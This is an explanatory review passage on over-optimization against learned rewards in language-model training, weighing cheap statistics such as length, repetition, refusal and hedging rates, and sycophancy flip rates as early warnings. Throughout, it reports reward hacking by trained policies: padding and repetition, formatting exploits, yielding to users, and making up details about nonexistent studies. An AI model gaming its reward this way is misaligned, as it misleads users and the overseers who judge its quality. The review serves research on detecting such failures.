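# Cheap behavioral statistics as early warnings of over-optimization against a learned reward

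## What over-optimization is and what an early warning would have to do

Developers of language models usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This works up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while people find the answers worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. Paying people to compare answers is the direct way to catch it, but this is slow and expensive, so teams also track numbers that cost almost nothing to collect, such as answer length or the share of requests the model refuses. It is still an open question whether these numbers change before people notice the decline, and how often they change when nothing is wrong.

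### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard procedure. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, show people a prompt with two responses, and record which response they prefer. They then fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number r for each response. The fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

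P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 1 means people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself.

Next comes the maximizing. The language model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most teams subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

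maximize: average reward − β × KL distance

The KL distance is a response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the starting model, averaged over responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the starting model.

There are other ways to optimize against a learned reward. In best-of-n, the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. The policy still defines a learned reward implicitly, equal to β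 times the log of how much more probable it makes a response than the starting model did. In a fourth method, an AI judge grades each response against a written rubric. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts. A judge can easily check the rubric item that requires exactly five distinct artifacts, but can be fooled on the one that asks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity.

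In every case, the rising number is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy. They argue that with human feedback, the gap opens because one number has to summarize varied preferences that depend on context. An AI judge adds its own blind spots and linguistic biases. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting such flaws instead of doing the task better.

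Checking the proxy reward on held-out prompts can expose ordinary overfitting but not over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, but an over-optimized policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, because the fault lies in what the reward measures.

### Early relative to what?

People who write about early warning often confuse three moments. The onset is the training step at which exploitation of a flaw in the proxy reward first becomes measurable. The quality peak is the step at which true quality, or the best available measure of it (the gold reward), is highest. The notice point is when people first report that the outputs have become worse or rate them lower. For a released model, those people may be its users, as happened when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering.

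In a hypothetical run, padding becomes measurable at step 300, quality peaks at step 500, and raters complain at step 900. An alarm at step 600 gives the team 300 steps of warning before the complaints, but it comes 100 steps too late to stop at the best model and 300 steps after the onset of measurable padding. The onset can easily precede the peak, since real improvement elsewhere may outweigh the harm from the early padding.

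The notice point also depends on how often anyone looks. A team that reads outputs once a month will measure a longer lead for the same alarm than a team that reads them daily. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that teams do not run human preference evaluation inline with training, so loss and reward curves can look healthy until a review after deployment. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that an available signal would have revealed if anyone had set it up. Behavioral statistics can help only with failures that show up in the text. Bajaj cites one from a deployed system, where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of the outputs fell 6.5-fold.

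### The candidate statistics

From here on, "warning statistic" means a number that a team can calculate from a model's outputs with little compute and without human labels or a large judge model.

| Statistic | Recipe | Cost beyond normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | Average tokens (words or word pieces) per response | None; common training software logs it |
| Distinct-n | Number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of all n-word sequences; a repetition rate counts the recurring ones | One pass over the text on an ordinary processor |
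| Refusal rate | Share of responses to a fixed prompt set that match a phrase list, or that a small classifier labels as refusals | Hundreds or thousands of extra responses, plus the classifier |
| Hedging rate | Matches to a list of hedging words per 1,000 words | One pass over the text |
| Flip rate | Share of correct first answers that the model drops after the user disagrees | Two responses per question, three with a control |

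Response length is the easiest statistic to collect but the hardest to interpret. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) recommends investigating when mean length changes by more than 30% from its level before reinforcement learning. Von Csefalvay also claims that length changes precede more obvious failures by hundreds of steps, but gives no data for this. The mean understates growth when responses are cut off at the maximum length, so it helps to separately track the responses that ended naturally.

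Growing response length doesn't always indicate over-optimization, because longer answers can be better. Lambert describes Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in training and which climbed ten places on Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, the pattern to worry about is a median length that climbs steadily while correctness stays flat. Detecting that pattern requires tasks with checkable answers, where a learned reward is least needed. Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward model. In early tests for ZAYA1-8B, a model from the company Zyphra, responses kept getting longer without any gain in reward. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) attributes the growth to the drift penalty. Parts of each long response came from an outdated copy of the policy, and the estimated penalty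 for those parts was negative on average. Subtracting a negative penalty adds a bonus, and the bonus accumulated with length. A length alarm would have detected a real problem there, but the problem was not over-optimization against the reward model.

Distinct-n has a fault that ties it to length. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that it falls sharply as texts get longer, even when the underlying distribution of words stays fixed. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Draw 10,000 words at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 equally likely ones, and distinct-1 comes to about 0.85. Draw 20,000 and it is about 0.73. A policy whose answers double in length will thus look more repetitive with no other change, and a team watching both statistics may take one event for two. Liu and colleagues divide the number of different words, N,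 by the number that random drawing would produce:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

where V is the vocabulary size and C the total number of words. Across ten dialogue systems on one dataset, the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62. A simpler remedy is to compute the share of different words inside a sliding window of 100 words and average the results, a measure known as MATTR.

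None of this helps detect gibberish. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a self-verification signal wrote stories with stray symbols in the middle of sentences. Random symbols raise distinct-n, so Zyphra also tracked the share of tokens from the top tenth of the tokenizer's ID range, a rough marker of rare tokens.

Searching for stock phrases is the way to detect refusals that takes the least computation. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an AI", against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly those worded indirectly. Pattern matching can also overcount refusals. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) flagged more responses than human annotators did. Small classifiers are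 more accurate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching.

The 93% figure makes the phrase list look better than it is, because nearly half of that sample consisted of refusals. The list also flagged about 4 of the 106 responses that complied. If those error rates carried over to a set of harmless prompts, of which the policy refuses 4%, the measured refusal rate would be about 5.9%, and most of the flagged responses would not be refusals. If the true rate rose to 7%, the measured rate would be about 7.5%, so a three-point rise would appear as a rise of only 1.6 points. If training changed the wording of the model's refusals, the count would change even if the model refused the same prompts.

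Hedging counts have a similar weakness, with fewer checks on it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) uses a careful method that counts 51 single words and 18 phrases, matching the phrases first and masking them so that their words do not count twice. Reports from two ways of organizing AI agents contained 3.3 and 5.0 hedges per 1,000 words. But a word list does not account for context. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which uses 57 words, a hedge inside a quotation counts the same as one in the author's own voice. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), Chen's keyword scores treated "never absolutely totally confident" as a mark of high certainty. The hedging list included "risk", an ordinary noun in talk about finance, but not "I think". In interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, keyword counts gave a correlation of 0.85 between negative and emphatic language, which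 fell to 0.21 when a language model classified the same sentences in context.

Measuring agreement with the user takes more work. The evaluator asks a question with a known answer, leaves the model's reply in the conversation, adds a line of disagreement and asks again. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that abandons a correct answer when the user offers no new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The flip rate should count only abandoned correct answers. Some of these flips would happen even without the disagreement, so Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with that line deleted and subtracted the flips that still occurred. On some arithmetic items, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any pressure.

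How readily a model changes its answer depends on how the disagreement is worded. On moral vignettes, Huang and Zhang found that the ranking of ten models under a stated opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under a mere challenge to the answer (correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. A policy could therefore become more pliable under one kind of pressure while a test using the other showed no change. Formatting also affects results, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites format changes that preserve meaning but shift accuracy by up to 76 points. To measure a trend, a team has to keep the questions, wording and format fixed for the whole run, and should probably include both kinds of pressure.

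### Four tests

The first criterion for an early warning is its lead time, the number of training steps, nats of KL distance or days between the alarm and the notice point. A study that dates only the onset of over-optimization or the quality peak measures a different quantity.

The second test is how often the statistic gives a false alarm on a healthy run, meaning one in which true quality was still rising when training stopped. The third is how often it misses a decline, never crossing its threshold in a run where quality fell. These two error rates trade off against each other. *SAGA* (2026), which trains small models for Nordic languages, flags a model if MATTR drops by more than 0.10, if the repetition rate for four-word sequences exceeds 0.15, or if the reward's own parser accepts far more than an independent parser does. Flagging a model when it meets any one of these criteria leads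 to fewer misses but more false alarms than requiring several.

Finally, an early warning would have to keep working once someone optimizes the statistic itself. Zyphra measured repetition by compressing each response in chunks, and gave zero reward to any response with a chunk that shrank below 5% of its original size. Once training penalizes repetition this way, the absence of a warning may mean that the repetition has gone, or that it has taken a form the compressor doesn't detect.

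### How many outputs, and how many alarms

Suppose the refusal rate rises from 4% to 7% between two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and a perfect detector reads 500 responses at each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.07 × 0.93/500) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so the rise amounts to about 2 standard errors. With 2,000 responses per checkpoint it amounts to about 4. The phrase list, which shrinks the rise to 1.6 points, would need the 2,000 responses just to get back to 2.

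Suppose the team tracks five statistics at 50 checkpoints and raises an alarm whenever chance alone would produce so large a change less than 1% of the time. That makes 250 tests, so a run where nothing is wrong will average about 2.5 false alarms. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. In practice they are correlated, because neighboring checkpoints resemble each other and changes in length also change distinct-n. The average is still 2.5, but the false alarms cluster, so some healthy runs have none and others have many.

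The 1% threshold corresponds to about 2.6 standard errors. With 500 prompts, the real rise in refusals would cross it only about three times in ten. To reduce false alarms to one in ten runs, the team would need to tighten the threshold to 0.04%, or about 3.5 standard errors. Even a test with 2,000 prompts would then detect the rise only about three times in four.

These calculations account only for sampling noise. Healthy training also changes response length, hedging and refusals for good reasons, and Lambert notes that the random seed alone can have a meaningful effect on the final model. Estimating a usable false-alarm rate therefore requires several healthy runs of the same recipe, which takes far more compute than calculating the statistic.

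## Why quality rises and then falls: theory and measured curves

Length, hedging and refusals change even in healthy runs, because optimizing a proxy reward shifts every feature the proxy favors, whether or not that feature improves answers. A short calculation shows this and also gives the condition under which quality starts to fall, which differs from the condition under which a statistic drifts.

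### Why statistics drift

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL distance, has an exact solution if the policy can be any distribution over responses. For each prompt, the solution multiplies the starting model's probability of a response y by an exponential weight:

π_b(y) = π_0(y) × e^(b·r(y)) / Z(b)

Here π_0 is the starting model, r(y) is the proxy reward, b equals 1/β, and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At b = 0 the policy is the starting model, and as b grows, probability shifts toward responses with high proxy reward.

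Let g be any number that depends on the response, such as its length. Since Z(b) is just the average weight, the mean of g under the new policy is

mean_b(g) = mean_0(g·e^(b·r)) / mean_0(e^(b·r))

and differentiating this ratio with respect to b gives

rate of change = mean_b(g·r) − mean_b(g) × mean_b(r) = Cov_b(g, r)

So the statistic changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward across the current policy's responses to one prompt. If longer answers tend to score higher, mean length rises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this relationship to explain why preference training can make models more agreeable. It shows that for small b, the total change is about b × Cov_0(g, r), which depends only on the starting model and the reward model.

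The formula also applies to the rewards themselves. The proxy reward changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls as b grows. The gold reward changes at the rate Cov_b(gold, proxy). Quality improves as long as the better answers among those the policy currently writes tend to get higher proxy rewards, and it peaks when that covariance reaches zero. A length alarm responds to the covariance between length and the proxy reward, which can stay large throughout training while quality rises, stalls or falls.

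For a yes-or-no behavior such as refusing, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times a reward gap, where p is the share of responses with the behavior and the gap is their average reward minus that of the other responses. With b = 0.1 and a gap of 1, a behavior found in half of responses becomes about 2.5 percentage points more common, but one found in 1% of responses gains only 0.1 points. Rare behaviors therefore increase slowly at first, even when the reward model gives them much higher scores.

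Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of drift. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 responses endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average, a positive gap, for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then ran best-of-n with a different model, agreement with the mistake became more common as n grew on prompts with a positive gap and rarer on those with a negative gap.

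A team could make the same kind of forecast for length or hedging before training begins, by scoring several responses per prompt from the starting model. Drift that matches the forecast is the expected result of optimizing against the reward model. A departure from the forecast might be a better warning than the drift itself, though Shapira and colleagues don't test this.

Such forecasts have a limited range, because the covariance changes as the policy moves. At large b, a handful of rare responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of drift. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give an example from real training runs. They measured how much of the newly gained proxy reward with no matching gold reward disappeared when they stripped the formatting from responses. In one combination of policy and reward model, formatting accounted for −20% of it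 at step 100 and 35% at step 600. It accounted for none under best-of-n, which can only select among the starting model's responses, so samples from that model would not have revealed what the policy had learned.

In the same experiments, responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion had much lower gold reward than other responses, by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations, but about the same proxy reward. With the covariance this close to zero, training hardly changed the policies' tendency to adopt such suggestions. However, one of the two reward models scored confident made-up details higher than an admission of ignorance, and the policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of test questions, compared with 83% and 95% for the starting models. A statistic can therefore stay flat while a harmful behavior that the reward model doesn't penalize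 persists, or while a harm that the statistic doesn't measure grows.

### A worked example

Suppose every response has two features, substance s and length L. Under the starting model they are independent standard normals, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model counts them equally, while true quality benefits from extra length at first and then suffers from it:

proxy = s + L

gold = s + 0.5L − 0.25L²

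Reweighting a standard normal by e^(b·s) moves its mean to b and leaves its spread unchanged, so both features now have mean b. Each adds b²/2 to the KL distance, for a total of b². Researchers usually plot over-optimization against d, the square root of the KL distance, and in this example d is simply b. The mean of L² is d² + 1, of which the 1 was there at the start, so

gold gain = d + 0.5d − 0.25d² = 1.5d − 0.25d²

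Quality peaks at d = 3, where the derivative, 1.5 − 0.5d, is zero. By d = 6, quality has fallen back to its starting value.

Suppose a team measures length on 400 prompts, with one response to each, and knows the starting mean precisely. The standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05. An alarm set at 3 standard errors fires when mean length has risen by 0.15, at d = 0.15. By then, quality has risen by about a tenth of its possible gain. The alarm fires at a KL distance of about 0.02 nats, while quality peaks at 9 nats.

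If we delete the squared term, so that gold = s + 0.5L, the starting model, the proxy reward and the trained policy stay the same. The alarm still fires at d = 0.15, but the gold gain is now 1.5d, so quality never falls.

| d | Rise in mean length | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain without the squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (alarm) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
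| 3 (peak) | 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 9 |

When the alarm fires, the two runs differ in gold reward by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the standard error on 400 prompts, so even perfect gold scores wouldn't distinguish them.

With more data, the alarm fires earlier but gives no more information about the peak. With 40,000 prompts, it fires at d = 0.015, ten times earlier than with 400. The alarm can also fire before the peak when length and reward are only weakly correlated. For small shifts, a statistic moves by about √2 × ρ × d of its own standard deviations, where ρ is its correlation with the proxy reward. In the example, ρ is 0.71. If ρ were only 0.1, the alarm on 400 prompts would still fire at about d = 1.1, well before the peak.

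A higher threshold would avoid such early alarms, but choosing one requires knowing how much excess length hurts. If the coefficient on L² were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the peak would move out to d = 7.5, and a team that tolerates a rise of two standard deviations would stop far too early. If the coefficient were 0.5, the peak would move in to d = 1.5, and the same team would stop too late.

In the example, length alone contributes 0.5d − 0.25d² to quality. Onset comes at d = 1, where this contribution starts to shrink, and quality peaks later, at d = 3.

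### Two kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind it, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Two of these mechanisms correspond to the two versions of the example.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Some of the selection goes toward height that doesn't help anyone play. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the loss when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. For each point of proxy reward gained, the expected gain in gold reward is

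Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a real gain in gold reward. This fraction stays the same however hard one optimizes, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. The fraction is also constant in the example without the squared term, where the gold reward rises by 0.75 for every point of proxy reward.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy into a region where the old correlation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and a policy trained on it will make answers longer even after that stops improving them. This mechanism corresponds to the squared term. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to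 interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. This is a serious difficulty for early warning, because the extremal part causes the decline in quality but may leave hardly any trace beforehand. The drift that appears from the start comes from the regressional part, which does not cause the decline.

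This suggests comparing mean length with the range of lengths in the reward model's training data instead of with sampling noise. A mean length outside that range would at least indicate that the reward model is extrapolating, but it would be a false alarm whenever the extrapolation is right.

Quality can also fall without such a bend in the relationship. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is only weak. If they follow a power law with thicker tails than the goal's, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the highest-scoring responses. The damage would then be concentrated in a few responses with very large errors, and averages over a few hundred ordinary outputs could easily miss it.

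Of the remaining two mechanisms, causal Goodhart matters more for length. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model learns to favor length, and the policy produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In the last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect to capture this because their models were too weak to do it.

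### The measured curves

Tracing a whole curve requires far more quality judgments than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

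In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. Measured from the starting model, the gold reward fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues interpret α as mostly reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. The worked example follows the best-of-n formula exactly, with α = 1.5 and β = 0.25.

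The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

where the gain is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gain is β times that distance. Dividing each formula by its peak value removes the constants, so the shape past the peak is the same for every reward model:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
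|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 times | 75% | 89% |
| 2 times | 0% | 61% |
| 2.7 times | Far below the starting model | 0% |

Both curves are nearly flat at the top. Without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run of this kind peaked at step 500, it would still have about 89% of its gain at step 750. People reading its outputs every day could easily miss the decline, so the notice point may come long after the quality peak. An alarm somewhat past the peak also loses little of the gain, since stopping 20% too late loses 2% of it.

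The formulas are less useful at the very start of training, when a sensitive alarm tends to fire. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high KL distances, but this was a weaker test because they had chosen the formula's form after seeing the results at high distances. The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward, and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

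With larger proxy reward models, quality peaked higher and later. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across model sizes while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak lies at exp(α/β − 1), so small reductions in β move it much further out. If α/β goes from 3 to 4, the peak moves out by a factor of 2.7. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

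Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This suggests that a team could calibrate an alarm on a small policy and use it on a large one, provided the reward model stays the same, but the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

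Training software already logs the KL distance, so a team that knew α and β could stop at the predicted distance without using behavioral statistics. But estimating α and β requires gold scores from earlier runs, and the estimates apply to only one reward model and one method.

They don't carry over between methods because best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL distance very differently. In best-of-n the distance is

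log n − (n − 1)/n

so even 60,000 draws per prompt amount to only 10 nats. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy again and again, each time from where the last step left it, and needs much more KL distance both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Some changes to a policy add KL distance without affecting either reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behavior a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods. By the same reasoning, a lead time of 2 nats under best-of-n has no fixed equivalent in a reinforcement learning run. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike.

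Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs did not raise the gold reward reached at any given KL distance. It only made the runs settle earlier, much like early stopping, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their training settings.

### The same shape without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO over-optimizes even though the policy has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

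Win rates first rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the training data, then got worse as the KL distance kept increasing. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. These curves are coarser than those of Gao and colleagues. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, and with 256 evaluation prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the location of each peak is only approximate.

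The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

For early warning, the most relevant finding from Rafailov and colleagues is that two statistics DPO training already produces are poor guides to win rate. One is implicit reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy's implied reward ranks the preferred response higher. It had little or no relationship to win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. The other statistic, training loss, predicted win rate no better.

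They explain this with a small example. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two responses minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison. The loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to responses in the dataset, so it doesn't measure what the policy would actually write.

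That is a good argument for behavioral statistics, since they come from the policy's own outputs. A repetition rate would at least rise if the third response were a repeated phrase. But any particular statistic may still change too late to serve as a warning. Length is also only one route to over-optimization, since Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with a length penalty still over-optimized.

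### Where the curves stand in 2026

An ensemble of reward models can prevent the decline. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models, using 25% wrong labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This eliminated over-optimization under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, and under reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Without the ensemble, eliminating over-optimization under reinforcement learning required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

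Among their individual reward models, the one with the worst validation loss did not over-optimize under best-of-n, while others with better losses did. Reward models trained on identical data can evidently differ in whether quality declines at all. Validation loss, the standard check on a reward model, doesn't identify the ones for which it will decline, which is a reason for caution about calibration.

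Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL distance. Up to about K = log M, more optimization can bring more quality. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no further information to exploit. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so that doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. This is a statement about growth, with unknown constants, and doesn't give a stopping point for any particular run. Nor does the bound predict a decline, since it merely stops rising.

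To test the part about data, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The peak gold reward closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, the R² was 0.992, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.990 for log M. For the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%, so the delay in over-optimization grows rather slowly with more data. The tests covered best-of-n and a direct application of the exponential reweighting formula to stored responses, but did not include training a policy.

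Wang and colleagues did train policies, with 1 to 2 billion parameters and an ordinary KL penalty. The proxy reward rose steadily for 600 steps, but the gold reward flattened out instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370, and the drop after that was too small to be statistically significant. Across all runs, the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. An exploratory run with a looser penalty did lose somewhat more gold reward than runs with tighter ones.

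They measure over-optimization with a capture index, which is 1 minus the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise would keep this index constant. In the run that peaked at step 370, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, which looks more like extremal Goodhart. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and reward model.

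If quality plateaus and never falls, there may be no notice point, and an alarm can only prevent wasted training. It is also unclear whether to count such a run as healthy when calculating false-alarm rates. Teams that use a standard KL penalty may see plateaus more often than the steep declines that occurred in the runs without one.

### What the studies recorded about behavior

These experiments measure true quality, or a stand-in for it, at many levels of optimization, so they would be ideal for finding early warnings if they also plotted a behavioral statistic on the same axis. None of the five studies provides a statistic that would give a lead time.

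| Study | Gold measure | Behavior recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | Sample best-of-n answers to one question |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate | Length on 256 prompts, but no length curve beside the win rate |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | A few sample answers |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Two 8B reward models | Length, formatting and other habits, but no test of which moved first |

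Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that in other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Coste and colleagues print samples from the end of optimization. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with reinforcement learning on a single reward model names the right one, then repeatedly calls it a major hub in nearly identical sentences. A repetition count would easily detect this. The over-optimized best-of-n answers are also poor, and one is partly made up, but they are short. This evidence is very thin, but it suggests that a length check could catch a reward-model failure under reinforcement learning and miss the same failure under best-of-n.

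Wang and colleagues come closest to a real comparison, and their results don't support length as a warning. Answers grew most, from 218 to 847 tokens, in a combination whose capture index ended at 0.43, and grew less in the two combinations with the worst indices, 0.61 and 0.66. Longer answers had slightly higher gold reward for the policy whose answers nearly quadrupled, but lower gold reward for the other policy. The researchers suspect the first policy was elaborating and the second was padding. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the excess proxy reward, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting.

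All five studies also use a model to judge quality, so they can show when quality peaks but not when readers would notice a decline. A gold reward model may miss the same flaws as the proxy, and its scores may shift in response to changes that no reader would mind.

Part of the gap would be cheap to close. To calculate the gold reward at every value of n, these researchers store a large number N of responses per prompt, sort them by proxy reward, and weight each by its chance of winning a draw of n. For the response in position i, counting from the lowest score, that chance is

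C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Replacing each response's gold reward with its length, or with a 1 if it refuses, gives the statistic's exact curve on the same axis. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts, so this would require no new training and no new scoring. It would cover only best-of-n, where the policy can't learn new habits. For reinforcement learning, someone would have to save the outputs from every checkpoint.

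## When people notice: studies with human raters

Finding the notice point means asking people, and not a gold reward model, to rate policies at several strengths of optimization.

### Curves drawn from human judgments

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimized a series of policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked paid labelers whether they preferred each policy's summaries to the posters' own. Labelers liked the lightly optimized policies better than the starting model. With heavier optimization, they preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the predicted preference rose. Each policy came from a separate run with its own penalty, so the results relate the decline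 to KL distance, not to training steps.

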